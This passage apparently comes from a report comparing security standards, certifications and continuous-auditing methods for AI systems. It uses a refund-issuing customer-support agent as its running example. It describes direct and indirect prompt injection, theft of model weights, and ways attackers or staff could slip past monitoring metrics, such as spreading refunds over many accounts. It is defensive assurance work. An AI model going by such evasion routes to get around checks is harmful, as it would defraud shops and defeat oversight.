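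The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's industry committee is provisionally due to vote on it in January 2027, and the full Parliament in March (Tar and Newman, 2026, *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*). Member states were due to continue negotiating under Ireland's presidency of the Council in the second half of 2026 (Tar, 2026, *EU cybersecurity rules compromise expected in early June*).

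The proposal's stated reasons mention AI mainly as a technology that changes how attackers and defenders work. A posture certificate would cover the vendor as an organisation, so for the support agent it would have much the same limits as ISO/IEC 27001. Certification matters more for AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, because a certificate could support a legal presumption that the system meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements. ETSI's *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity* (2024), a presentation by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, identifies this possibility. An ordinary customer-support agent is unlikely to be classed as high-risk.

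### The choice for the support agent

| Standard | What the assessor examines | Who does it | Result | How long it holds | What stays open for the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company's management of security | Certification body | Certificate | Three years, with surveillance audits at least yearly | Whether the agent resists attacks |
| SOC 2 | Controls over a described service | Licensed accountants | Report with an opinion; Type 2 adds test results | Type 1 covers a date, Type 2 usually three to twelve months | How often attacks succeed, unless someone tests this separately |
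| NIST SP 800-53 | Controls selected for a system | Agency's chosen assessor, or one a private company hires | Assessment report; an agency may then authorise the system | No fixed term in the catalogue | What success rate is acceptable |
| Common Criteria / EUCC | A product and its claimed security functions | Licensed laboratory and certification body | Certificate | Up to five years under EUCC | The model, if the security target covers only the ordinary code |
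| IEC 62443 | Industrial systems, components, development or operation | Certification bodies under several schemes | Usually a certificate | Depends on the scheme | Nearly everything, since the agent is not industrial |

The vendor should choose a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering security, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity, and use NIST SP 800-53 to write its controls in enough detail to test. Shops can see the auditor's tests and any exceptions in the report. The vendor can also include product-specific controls, such as the $200 limit and the rule that a person must approve a customer's third refund in a month. The auditor can read the code for both, try a refund of $201 and check that nobody weakened either rule during the period the report covers.

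A new vendor might start with a Type 1 report and follow it with a three-month Type 2 period, so shops don't have to wait a year for evidence that the controls work. If many European customers ask for ISO/IEC 27001, the vendor can add it later and reuse much of the evidence. EUCC is a poor fit for an agent that changes every two weeks, especially since the certificate would probably exclude the model.

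The SOC 2 report still won't establish that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds. The vendor could include that limit in its commitments to shops, which would give the auditor a reason to ask for evidence. But accountants are not necessarily skilled at attacking language models, so the vendor needs an assessor who is. That assessor should report the result separately.

### Extending old standards or writing new ones

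People who favour extending existing standards point out that companies already have auditors, evidence and procedures for them. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* proposes adding AI risks to the existing SOC 2 framework, whose general principles of risk assessment and control apply to any technology. This argument works well for the carry-over controls. For example, a thief who copies model weights with a stolen password has exploited an access control failure. A separate AI standard would mostly repeat existing rules on access control, and the vendor would have to pay two assessors to examine the same controls.

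The case for separate standards rests on the controls that are hard to apply to AI systems. Generic instructions to "manage vulnerabilities" don't specify which attacks an assessor should try, how often to repeat them or how to judge a model whose training data came from someone else. The accounting profession seems to see the gap too. Alongside the SOC 2 revision, AICPA is piloting a certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

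ENISA's presentation supports part of each position. ENISA judges some general standards ready to use for AI and others in need of adaptation. It also says that data traceability and testing procedures need AI-specific requirements. In one example, a clinic rents a cloud platform, trains a model on patients' X-rays to detect osteoporosis, and sells the tool to other clinics. The certification option ENISA gives is a scheme for cloud services, then still a draft. ENISA lists retraining and the supply chain among the remaining challenges, and a certificate for the cloud platform would not resolve either for the clinics that buy the tool.

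Biometric systems offer a precedent for combining the two approaches. Like a language model, a fingerprint reader makes errors at some rate, and an attacker can try to fool it with a fake finger. Common Criteria could accommodate such products, but standards bodies supplemented it with ISO/IEC 19989, a method for measuring recognition errors and testing resistance to fakes. Language models are harder to test, because rewording a message takes an attacker much less effort than making another fake finger. It still makes sense to combine standards in this way for the support agent, with a general standard for the company and its servers and an AI-specific method for attacking the agent. Without an agreed method, an auditor who finds "prompt manipulation" among the points of focus has to decide alone how many attacks to try and how many successes to tolerate.

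## Choosing among security standards written for AI

Several organisations have written security standards specifically for AI, and most name prompt injection and require some kind of testing. They are much vaguer about how many attacks may succeed, so a vendor could satisfy most of them and still exceed its own limit of one successful attack in 1,000.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act and its draft standard

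Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the Act doesn't specify how many attacks may succeed.

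Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, objected that the article considers only the training of a model and ignores attacks on systems already in use. That goes too far, because attackers send manipulated inputs to running systems and also copy models by querying them, which CEN-CENELEC classes as a confidentiality attack. Her complaint about updates is stronger, because the Act sets no timetable for revising the "common specifications" that the Commission can write if the standards bodies don't produce standards. MITRE's catalogue of attacks grew by 18 techniques in two months of 2025, so a specification that nobody revised for three years would miss many new techniques.

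The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. On 7 May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone this to December 2027, according to the AI Governance Handbook, a personal reference site. Providers should confirm the new date in the EU's Official Journal. The vendor of an ordinary support agent probably has no deadline under Article 15, but would have one if it adapted the agent to screen job applicants.

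The draft standard meant to support Article 15 is prEN 18282. CEN-CENELEC sent it to national standards bodies for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule, and planned to publish the final version on 12 January 2027. Following the standard will give providers legal protection only after the EU has also cited it in the Official Journal. Providers that follow it can then presume that they meet the requirements it covers.

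Under the draft, a provider first lists the system's assets and the circumstances in which people use it. It then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks matter, chooses measures, tests them and documents the work. The tests cover resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, leaks of confidential information and exploitation of the model. They also include red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The provider has to consider how much the attacker knows, and must also test at certain points in the system's life.

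The draft defines two kinds of prompt injection, which match the two attackers in the support agent's scope. In direct prompt injection, a customer types hostile instructions into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides hostile instructions in a document that an honest customer forwards. The draft is more than 50 pages long, but its section on measures for generative AI takes up about one page, and its section on acceptance criteria is even shorter. Because that section is written for everything from X-ray classifiers to chatbots, it is unlikely to have room for a maximum success rate for each kind of attack.

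Where a security technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This exception is sensible for prompt injection, which nobody knows how to eliminate. The vendor could argue, for example, that the $200 cap in the refund tool's code compensates for a model that attackers sometimes fool. A careless provider could also use it to avoid expensive tests, so the assessor has to judge each justification.

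The draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting servers and networks, so a provider that follows it still needs one of the general standards.

### ETSI's baseline and NIST's guidance

In April 2025, ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a technical specification (TS 104 223) based on a UK government code of practice. At the end of 2025, ETSI made it a full European standard, EN 304 223, a step that involves a vote by national standards bodies. The standard is broader than prEN 18282 because it isn't limited to high-risk systems, but following it brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

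The baseline has 13 principles, which run from the design of a system to its disposal. Each principle has detailed provisions, with a list of who must carry out each one. For the support agent, the model supplier is a developer, and the vendor is both a developer and a system operator. Because the vendor rents the model, it can use this division to see which duties it can perform itself and which it must write into the supplier's contract.

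The baseline requires developers to test every model and system for security before release. It recommends independent testers with relevant skills but doesn't require them, so a vendor whose own staff did all the testing could still conform. Vendors can download the standard for free and use it as a design checklist.

In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, adapted to a particular use. The single-agent overlay would suit the vendor well, since the vendor has already chosen SP 800-53 for writing its controls. Without the overlay, it has to work out for itself which of more than 1,000 controls apply.

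The second project, the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft of December 2025 covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first is directly about the support agent. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* classes the profile as risk-management guidance, so a vendor can use it to organise its work but can't show a shop a certificate for it.

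### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Organisations will probably hear about ISO/IEC 42001 more often than any other AI standard. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to assess AI risks, treat them and review its own work. Certification bodies audit organisations against it in much the same way as they do against ISO/IEC 27001.

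Suppose the vendor's procedures require it to attack its own agent every quarter. In the latest round, one attack in 20 succeeds, and the responsible manager signs a plan to halve that rate within a year. An auditor would find that the vendor ran the test, recorded the result, assigned someone to deal with it and followed its own procedure. The vendor could keep its certificate even though attacks succeeded 50 times as often as the support agent's main claim allows.

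This is because the certification covers a management system rather than a product. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, governs bodies that certify products. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a company may not put its management-system certification mark on a product, because buyers might think the product itself was certified.

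The certificate is still useful evidence that the vendor has reliable routines, but a shop that wants to know whether attackers can get refunds also needs test results for the agent.

### Schemes that already issue results

HITRUST, a US certification organisation that began in health care, offers an AI security certification as an add-on to its general security assessments. An outside assessor checks up to 44 AI-specific requirements, then HITRUST reviews the assessor's work and issues the certificate. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on which general assessment it is added to. This suits a company that already has a HITRUST certificate because its hospital customers require one. The support agent's vendor sells to online shops, so it would have to pay for a general assessment that few of its customers ask for.

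The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls with separate instructions for different companies in the supply chain. The vendor counts as an "application provider" because it builds a product on someone else's model. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) list what auditors should check for each control. Independent assessments must take place at least once a year and in response to significant changes or new risks.

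Companies can publish their results against the matrix through the alliance's STAR for AI programme. The first level is a self-assessment, so a shop has to look up a listing's level to find out whether anyone outside the company has examined the product.

AIUC-1 comes closest to what the shops need, because it applies to a particular agent and includes test attacks by outsiders. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. According to KPMG, certificate holders include KPMG itself, the coding tool Cursor, and Fin, which makes a customer-service agent.

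Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the certification process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first helps the company find and close gaps in its controls. It then attacks the agent, using prompt injection among other methods, and tests for data leaks and unsafe tool calls. Next, an outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. AIUC itself then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first auditor AIUC authorised, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the same kind of audit.

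AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the requirements then in force. It also works through an example that could have come from the support agent, an attempt to make an unauthorised refund. The company must show that it restricts the agent to approved tools, sets transaction limits on those tools, and records every call. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions. AIUC-1 makes human approval of sensitive actions optional, so the vendor's rule about a customer's third refund in a month goes further than the standard requires.

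An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and a company has to repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. For an agent with 26 releases a year, quarterly tests would cover four versions instead of the one covered by a yearly test, but the other 22 would still reach customers without an outside test. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the most recent quarterly results.

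He also criticises how AIUC-1 sets its scope. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to submit, with which tools and data, and could leave out the refund tool.

A further weakness is that AIUC writes the standard, authorises the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which charged the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money, because their insurance business would have to pay for the losses. The argument has some force, but only for losses that AIUC insures, so a shop whose vendor never bought the insurance gets less protection from this incentive.

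In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they are now piloting. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

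The two parts fit together well because accountants examine the vendor's organisation and servers, while AIUC's testers attack the agent. But "comprehensive" somewhat overstates the coverage, since neither SOC 2 nor the requirements that AIUC sent to the Board set a maximum attack success rate.

### RAND's security levels for model weights

The schemes above say little about how strong an attacker the supplier's defences should withstand. For model weights, the usual reference is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. It describes 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels. A system is at a given level if it can probably stop an attacker of the matching strength:

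| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | A criminal group or a dishonest insider | Up to $1 million and several months |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | Up to $10 million and about a year |
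| SL5 | One of the most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion and several years |

Most of the measures recommended for the lower levels are good conventional security. The higher levels need much more, including strict limits on how many copies of the weights exist and on which software and people can access them. In 2024 the RAND researchers thought no AI company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would take years and require help from governments.

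To claim a level, a supplier has to state which kind of attacker it is defending against, whereas "We protect our weights with industry-leading security" could describe SL2 or SL4. The highest levels are hard to verify. An assessor could hire a team to spend several months and $1 million trying to steal the weights, which would be a fair test of SL3. Nobody will spend $1 billion to test SL5, so an assessor would have to rely on a review of the design and on smaller attacks against parts of it. RAND doesn't issue certificates for any level.

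If the support agent's vendor rents the model, it has no weights to protect, but it should ask which security level the supplier aims for and who has checked. A thief who copied the weights wouldn't get any refunds directly, but could practise prompt injection on the copy indefinitely without the supplier or the vendor seeing the failed attempts.

### A study that scored the gaps

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tried to measure the security gaps in AI governance documents. It covers NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, a trustworthy-AI checklist written for the European Commission. None of the three is primarily a security standard, as the study acknowledges, but many organisations use them as if they were.

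Five researchers read the documents line by line and noted each recommendation that could weaken security if someone followed it as written. They rated the probability of each problem from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, and multiplied the two. Four practitioners then reviewed a selection, mostly of the highest-rated problems, and the researchers dropped those that the practitioners rejected. The study reports 136 concerns. It concludes that NIST's framework leaves 69% of the identified risks unaddressed, and that ALTAI leaves 75% of high-risk concerns unaddressed and the ICO toolkit 80%.

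Those percentages are the share of all concerns found in a document that were rated high or extremely high, so they don't show how many serious concerns the document has. A document with a single concern, rated high, would have a gap of 100% and look worse than one with 50 high and 50 low concerns, which would have a gap of 50%.

The figures also conflict. The study's counts of high-rated concerns give about 63% for NIST, 61% for ALTAI and 63% for the ICO toolkit, so the three barely differ. Elsewhere the study puts NIST's gap at 56%. One of its tables also swaps the totals for NIST (78) and ALTAI (28).

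Even with correct arithmetic, the scores would depend on judgement. The researchers agreed closely about which passages were a concern, with reliability of 0.84 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. But people with similar training can agree and all be wrong, and the study didn't check the ratings against how often such problems cause breaches. Small differences of opinion also affect the scores. Rating a problem of severity 3 as "likely" instead of "occasional" raises its score from 9 to 12.

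The examples are more useful than the totals. The researchers found that NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them and to "regular tracking" without giving a frequency. Assessors can look for similarly vague wording in newer documents. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that a company red-teams "periodically", which could mean every week or every two years.

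### Prompt injection in four documents

A standard can address prompt injection by requiring a policy, a test or a result. If it requires only a policy, the vendor has to write down how it handles attacks. If it requires a test, the test shows how the agent performed, but the agent can do badly and still meet the requirement. If it requires a particular result, an agent that performs badly enough fails.

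| Document | Policy or process | Test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Identify threats and document the measures chosen | Adversarial tests and red-teaming | Acceptance criteria, in under a page for all attacks |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Analyse threats and manage the risks | Security tests before release | No success rate |
| AI Controls Matrix v1.1 | Documented controls on inputs | Red-teaming "periodically" | The company's own acceptance criteria |
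| AIUC-1, July 2026 | A list of adversarial risks, and a process for fixing what testers find | Outside tests at least every three months | No success rate in the published requirements |

All four standards require more than a written policy. Under the AI Controls Matrix, an auditor has to confirm that the company reviews how well its input controls work, which is better than confirming only that an input filter exists. AIUC-1 has the strictest requirements for who tests and how often. AIUC also tells testers to record acceptance criteria, but the organisation that uses the agent decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

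Suppose a second vendor also faces 5,000 attempts a month, but attacks succeed against its agent 5% of the time. It would have 250 successful attacks a month, compared with the five allowed by the support agent's limit, and could lose up to $50,000 in refunds. Both vendors could have a policy, hire outside testers every quarter and keep a record of the fixes. AIUC might well refuse to certify the second vendor, but a shop couldn't predict that from the published requirements.

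There are reasons not to set one maximum attack success rate in a standard. A 1% rate may be tolerable for an agent that recommends shoes but far too high for one that moves money. The rate also depends heavily on the attacks used, so vendors would press for easy ones, and a limit that was strict when the committee wrote it might be lax two years later. A standard could still require each vendor to publish its own limit, the attacks it used and the result. Shops could then compare products, and committees wouldn't have to agree on a single figure.

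The support agent's vendor should choose AIUC-1 alongside its SOC 2 report, and use EN 304 223 as a checklist when designing new features. The AIUC-1 scope should name the refund and email tools and the model version. The vendor also has to fill gaps in the standard by giving the testers its limit of one success in 1,000 attempts and asking them to report the number of attempts and successes and the version they attacked.

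## Turning requirements into measurements that run continuously

AIUC-1 requires the vendor to set transaction limits on the support agent's tools, but a computer can't check that every night until someone decides which number to compute, from which records, and which values count as a failure. ETSI's specification for continuous auditing, TS 104 008, sets out a procedure for making these decisions and then running the checks automatically. It applies to all kinds of requirements for AI systems, including security.

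ETSI presents continuous auditing as a way for providers of high-risk systems to meet the intent of the EU AI Act. The Act doesn't require continuous auditing, but ETSI expects future harmonised standards to require something similar. How quickly the method detects failures depends on how often each measurement runs. ETSI (2026) said in its launch statement that providers and auditors could use it to detect failures "in real time", but one of the two worked examples in the specification runs weekly.

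### From a requirement to a report

In the first phase, scoping, the provider collects the laws, standards, contracts and internal policies that apply to its system and merges them into one document, the conformity specification. If these sources conflict, law outranks harmonised standards, which outrank industry practice and company policy.

In the second phase, operationalization, the provider turns this document into settings a computer can read. The provider names the relevant qualities, such as privacy or cybersecurity, lists the risks to each one, and writes a measurable requirement for each risk. Every requirement needs a frequency and at least one metric, and every metric needs a unit and a method of measurement. The people who rely on the system review and approve the resulting file, the operationalization specification, at the start and again only after significant changes to the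 system, its data or the requirements.

The other four phases form a loop. Scripts gather evidence, such as logs and test results, and compute the metrics. A program then analyses the results by comparing each value with its threshold, and a report gives the status of each requirement. For follow-up, the provider fixes whatever failed, and the next round of measurements shows whether the fix worked. A new round starts at set times, whenever the provider deploys a new model, and after events such as a security anomaly.

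ISO 19011, the international guideline for auditing management systems, has much the same phases, but people do most of the work:

| Phase | Ordinary audit under ISO 19011 | ETSI's continuous audit |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Auditors identify them for each audit | The provider keeps a standing document |
| Planning | Auditors set the objectives, scope and schedule | The provider also programs the metrics and data collection |
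| Evidence | Auditors interview, observe and read documents for a limited period | Scripts collect data from the system |
| Analysis | Auditors judge the evidence | Software compares values with thresholds |
| Reporting | One report at the end | A new status after each round |
| Follow-up | A separate check on the corrections | The next round of measurements |

The main advantage is speed. Traditional audits typically take place every six to twelve months, according to *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a description of the same method by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. A daily script would catch a new fault within a day, provided someone had written it to check for that kind of fault. A script can't notice a problem that nobody had thought to list, as an auditor interviewing an engineer might, so much more depends on the initial choice of metrics.

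### The three paths and the "living certificate"

The report can take three paths, depending on who needs to rely on it. In the self-assessment path, the provider reviews its own report and records that the system conforms. In the third-party path, the provider gives an independent body access to the report and the evidence, and that body reaches its own conclusion. In the certification path, an accredited certification body audits a report from either of the other paths and decides whether to issue a certificate.

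The certification body can also connect its software directly to the provider's evidence. ETSI calls the result a "living certificate", because new data can automatically renew, update or revoke it.

ETSI makes the provider liable for supplying the evidence without interruption and for its integrity, and the certification body liable for applying the scheme's decision rules correctly and impartially. For example, the vendor would be at fault if its script stopped copying refund records after an update, so that the data showed no violations. The certification body would be at fault if its software renewed the certificate despite violations in the data.

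Under this division, the vendor could supply complete and accurate data for a metric that is a poor measure of security, the certification body could apply its rules to that data perfectly, and the certificate would still mislead shops. In Fraunhofer FOKUS's version, a separate authority receives the assessment reports and decides on certificates, but it sees the same metrics. The rules of the certification scheme should therefore name someone who has to approve the metrics and answer for them.

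ETSI also has a mechanism for rented components, which would help vendors that depend on a model supplier. The vendor's software can query the supplier's own assessment results, so if the supplier fails a requirement, the vendor's status can also change. This would be much better than relying on last year's PDF report. But the vendor would inherit the supplier's choice of metrics, and the supplier would have to agree to publish its results in this form.

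### ETSI's example: personal data in support tickets

One of ETSI's worked examples is close to the support agent. A fictitious company, ACME, sells an assistant that reads customers' support tickets, summarises them and drafts replies for human staff. The risk is that names, email addresses or phone numbers end up in summaries or logs where they don't belong. ACME's specification looks like this:

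| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sources | Article 15 of the EU AI Act; Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
| Qualities | Privacy and accountability |
| Requirement | No clear-text personal data in answers or logs |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects personal data |
| Threshold | At most 0.5% |
| Measurement | A language-processing model looks for names, and pattern matching looks for email addresses and phone numbers |
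| Data | Production logs and a sample of outputs |
| Frequency | Weekly, and at every deployment |
| Responsible | Compliance for the requirement, quality engineering for the metric, machine learning operations for the measurement |
| Evidence kept for | 180 days |

The report covers version 1.4 of the system from 1 July to 1 August 2025. The scanner detected personal data in 0.3% of the items, which is below the threshold, so the report marks the requirement "pass" and the system "conformant". It also links to the scan results. ETSI calls the three responsible teams "assessors", but they are all ACME departments, so none is independent.

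The example shows how much a metric can differ from its requirement. The requirement allows no personal data, but the threshold allows it in fewer than one item in 200. ETSI explains that scanners raise false alarms and that ACME's engineers judged a rate below 0.5% acceptable. Allowing for false alarms makes sense, but ACME should then measure how many there are.

The scanner also misses some leaks. If it found only half of the real leaks and raised no false alarms, the measured 0.3% would mean a true rate of 0.6%, which is over the limit. ACME could even improve its score by switching to a scanner that misses more leaks.

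Pooling outputs and log entries can also hide a high rate of personal data in the outputs. Suppose ACME scans 90,000 log entries and 10,000 outputs and finds personal data in 300 items. That is 0.3% overall, but if all 300 are outputs, 3% of the outputs contain personal data. The metric also doesn't depend on whose data it is, so a reply that greets a customer by name counts the same as one that gives her a stranger's phone number.

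In ETSI's other example, a retail company forecasts demand with a model trained on past sales, and a daily script measures drift by comparing new data with the training data. The drift index reaches 0.27 and has been above the limit of 0.20 for three days in a row. The status in the report changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has eight days to retrain the model. Deploying the retrained model starts another round of measurements.

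### The same steps for the support agent's refund limit

The support agent's vendor has promised that no customer account will receive more than two refunds a month without a person's approval. Following ETSI's steps, it could write:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sources | The vendor's promise to shops; AIUC-1's requirement for transaction limits |
| Risk | An attacker who has fooled the model once repeats the trick |
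| Requirement | No account receives more than two refunds in any 30 days unless a person approves the extra ones |
| Metric | Number of refunds beyond the second that have no earlier approval on record |
| Threshold | 0 |
| Data | The payment company's refund records, matched with the vendor's approval log |
| Frequency | Daily, and after every release |
| Owner | The vendor's head of payments, who can switch off the refund tool |

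The wording "in any 30 days" closes a loophole. If the count reset each calendar month, an attacker could take two $200 refunds on 31 March and two more on 1 April, collecting $800 in two days without approval.

The threshold can be zero because ordinary code enforces the limit, so a single violation means the code has a bug or someone has bypassed it. The claim that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds needs a different kind of threshold, because testing a sample of attacks can only estimate that rate.

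The data come from the payment company because the vendor's own log would not include any refund that bypassed the refund tool. The scope was set on the assumption that no refund can bypass the tool, and the comparison tests that assumption every day.

A count of zero could also mean that the script has stopped working. The vendor should check that its own log and the payment company's records contain the same number of refunds, and treat missing data as a failure. The assessor can also open a test account at a cooperating shop and request three refunds in a week. The third should be held for approval, and all three requests should appear in the evidence. If any are missing, the evidence is incomplete.

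### OSCAL: controls and evidence that software can read

ETSI lists the information that an operationalization specification must contain but doesn't prescribe a file format. If every vendor invents its own format, every assessor will have to write new software for every client. The best-established common format for security controls is the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which NIST developed with industry. The draft white paper *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025) compares OSCAL to the shipping container, which spared dockworkers from handling every cargo differently.

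OSCAL has separate file types for different stages of the work. A catalogue lists controls, and a profile selects the ones that apply. Other files describe how a system implements those controls, what the assessor plans to test, what the tests found and what still needs fixing. NIST publishes SP 800-53, the catalogue the support agent's vendor uses to write its controls, in this format, so the vendor could load it without retyping it.

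The savings come mostly from reuse. The vendor can describe its refund limit once, in a file that its SOC 2 auditor, its certification body and a large shop can all load. If someone raises a threshold from 0 to 5, comparing the two versions of the file shows the change immediately, whereas in a 200-page document it could easily go unnoticed.

It is unclear how much money or time this saves. Iorga and Nguyen promise faster, cheaper and more accurate audits, but give no measurements. MeriTalk quotes Iorga, who directs the OSCAL programme, as saying that one design goal was to "compress months of audit into minutes". A speedup like that is plausible for copying documents and checking them for gaps, but not for testing an agent by attacking it or judging whether a metric is any good.

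US government purchasing is pushing companies towards OSCAL. According to FedRAMP, federal agencies had until 25 July 2026 to ensure their compliance tools could read and produce OSCAL or a successor format. FedRAMP also plans to include machine-readable data in every certification package under its newer process, 20x.

OSCAL was designed for conventional systems, so it has no standard fields for measurements such as a model's error rate. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes 16 additional properties. Some define the check, including its metric, its threshold and whether a failure should block the system, send a warning or only be logged. Three others record why the threshold is defensible, what remaining risk is acceptable and whom the company consulted. In this format, the support agent's threshold of 0 would come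 with a note explaining that ordinary code enforces the limit.

They tried the format on a credit-scoring model and on a system that outlines organs in medical scans. The software checked five controls for the credit model and found that one had failed. A ratio comparing age groups was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50, so the software automatically opened a repair item.

Correctly formatted results can still be inconsistent. The results table gives a ratio between men and women of 0.818, which is above the minimum of 0.80, but the rates reported for the two groups give 0.787, which would fail. The output files had passed NIST's format check, which only confirms that a file has the right structure.

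Cilla Ugarte and colleagues didn't test language models or systems already in use. Ugarte also founded the company that makes the software. The vendor can reasonably store its controls in OSCAL now, but other companies' tools may not be able to process the AI properties.

### What the measurements can miss

In ETSI's method, the provider defines the scope, chooses the metrics and thresholds, runs the scripts and hands over the results. An outside auditor must "verify or formally accept" the scope and metrics, so the auditor could accept them without testing whether they are any good.

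Suppose the vendor collects evidence only from conversations in English, while attackers succeed more often in Polish. The certification body would underestimate how often attacks succeed, even though every number it received was genuine. This could happen without any dishonesty, since the vendor's engineers might not read Polish.

Some requirements never appear in the report. ETSI's method accepts a source document only if someone can derive metrics from it and audit it continuously. Nobody has a good metric for whether the supplier's model contains a trojan, so that question would probably be left out. ETSI also excludes any risk that the provider decides to accept. The vendor could accept the risk of prompt injection through attachments, and the report would show "conformant" with no reference to attachments. A fair report would list the accepted risks and unmeasured requirements next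 to the status.

A vendor can also meet a metric without providing the security it stands for. The metric would still be zero if an attacker with 50 accounts took two refunds from each, worth up to $20,000 in total, and none needed approval. It would also be zero if the vendor's employee approved 400 extra refunds in an hour, spending nine seconds on each.

The vendor could add metrics for refunds per payment card and for the time spent on each approval. These would help until attackers switched cards and employees learned to wait a minute before approving. People who have to meet a target usually find the easiest way to meet it, so someone also has to look for problems that the metrics don't cover.

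To guard against bad metrics, ETSI requires the provider to justify each pass threshold by the system's use and risk level. The provider must also identify the sources of uncertainty in each measurement, including any AI in the measuring tools. Every result must be traceable through its metric to the original requirement.

These rules are sensible, but ETSI's example doesn't fully follow them. ACME's scanner uses an AI model to find names, yet neither the measurement record nor the report gives its error rate. The engineers justify the 0.5% threshold with little more than a statement that they consider it acceptable. The example is only an illustration, but many companies will copy it. Traceability also has limits, because it shows where a metric came from but not whether the metric is good.

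The most useful safeguard is to approve the operationalization specification before measurements begin, while outsiders can still object to a bad metric. A small online shop won't have the expertise to do this, so the assessor should approve the specification on behalf of all the shops. The vendor's contract with the assessor should also let the assessor add its own measurements and plant test cases without warning, and should require at least one source of data that the vendor doesn't control. Without these safeguards, a third-party assessor using ETSI's method could end up doing little more than checking the vendor's calculations.

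### Trustworthy AI Posture, which combines the results into one score

In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) propose a similar method with a different kind of result. A company starts with a claim that its management is willing to defend, then divides the claim into objectives, the objectives into risks, and the risks into tests. Each test has a success rate between 0 and 1, and each higher level's score is a weighted average of the scores below it. Every level also has its own pass threshold.

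Their example is a fictitious firm with 2,000 staff that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and an agent that answers questions about company policy. The firm claims that the system protects data and resists attacks:

| Risk and its weight | Test | Weight within the risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage, 60% | Files carry sensitivity labels | 35% | 0.78 |
| | Rules stop Copilot from summarising sensitive files | 35% | 0.85 |
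| | Logs record every interaction | 20% | 0.95 |
| | Controls on unapproved AI apps | 10% | 0.90 |
| Prompt injection and abuse, 40% | Automated attacks before release | 50% | 0.70 |
| | Protection against abusive prompts in use | 30% | 0.80 |
| | Login and device checks | 20% | 0.90 |

The data leakage score is 0.85. The prompt injection score is 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.77, which is below the 0.80 threshold, so this risk fails. The overall score is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.77, or 81.8%. The board's threshold is 80%, so the system gets the status "Green with Exceptions", even though three of the ten test injections succeeded.

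Even if every injection had succeeded, perfect results on the other six tests would have given a passing overall score of exactly 80% (0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.50). The average lets good file labels make up for a hijacked agent, but labels on files the agent is allowed to read won't stop an attacker who can hijack it.

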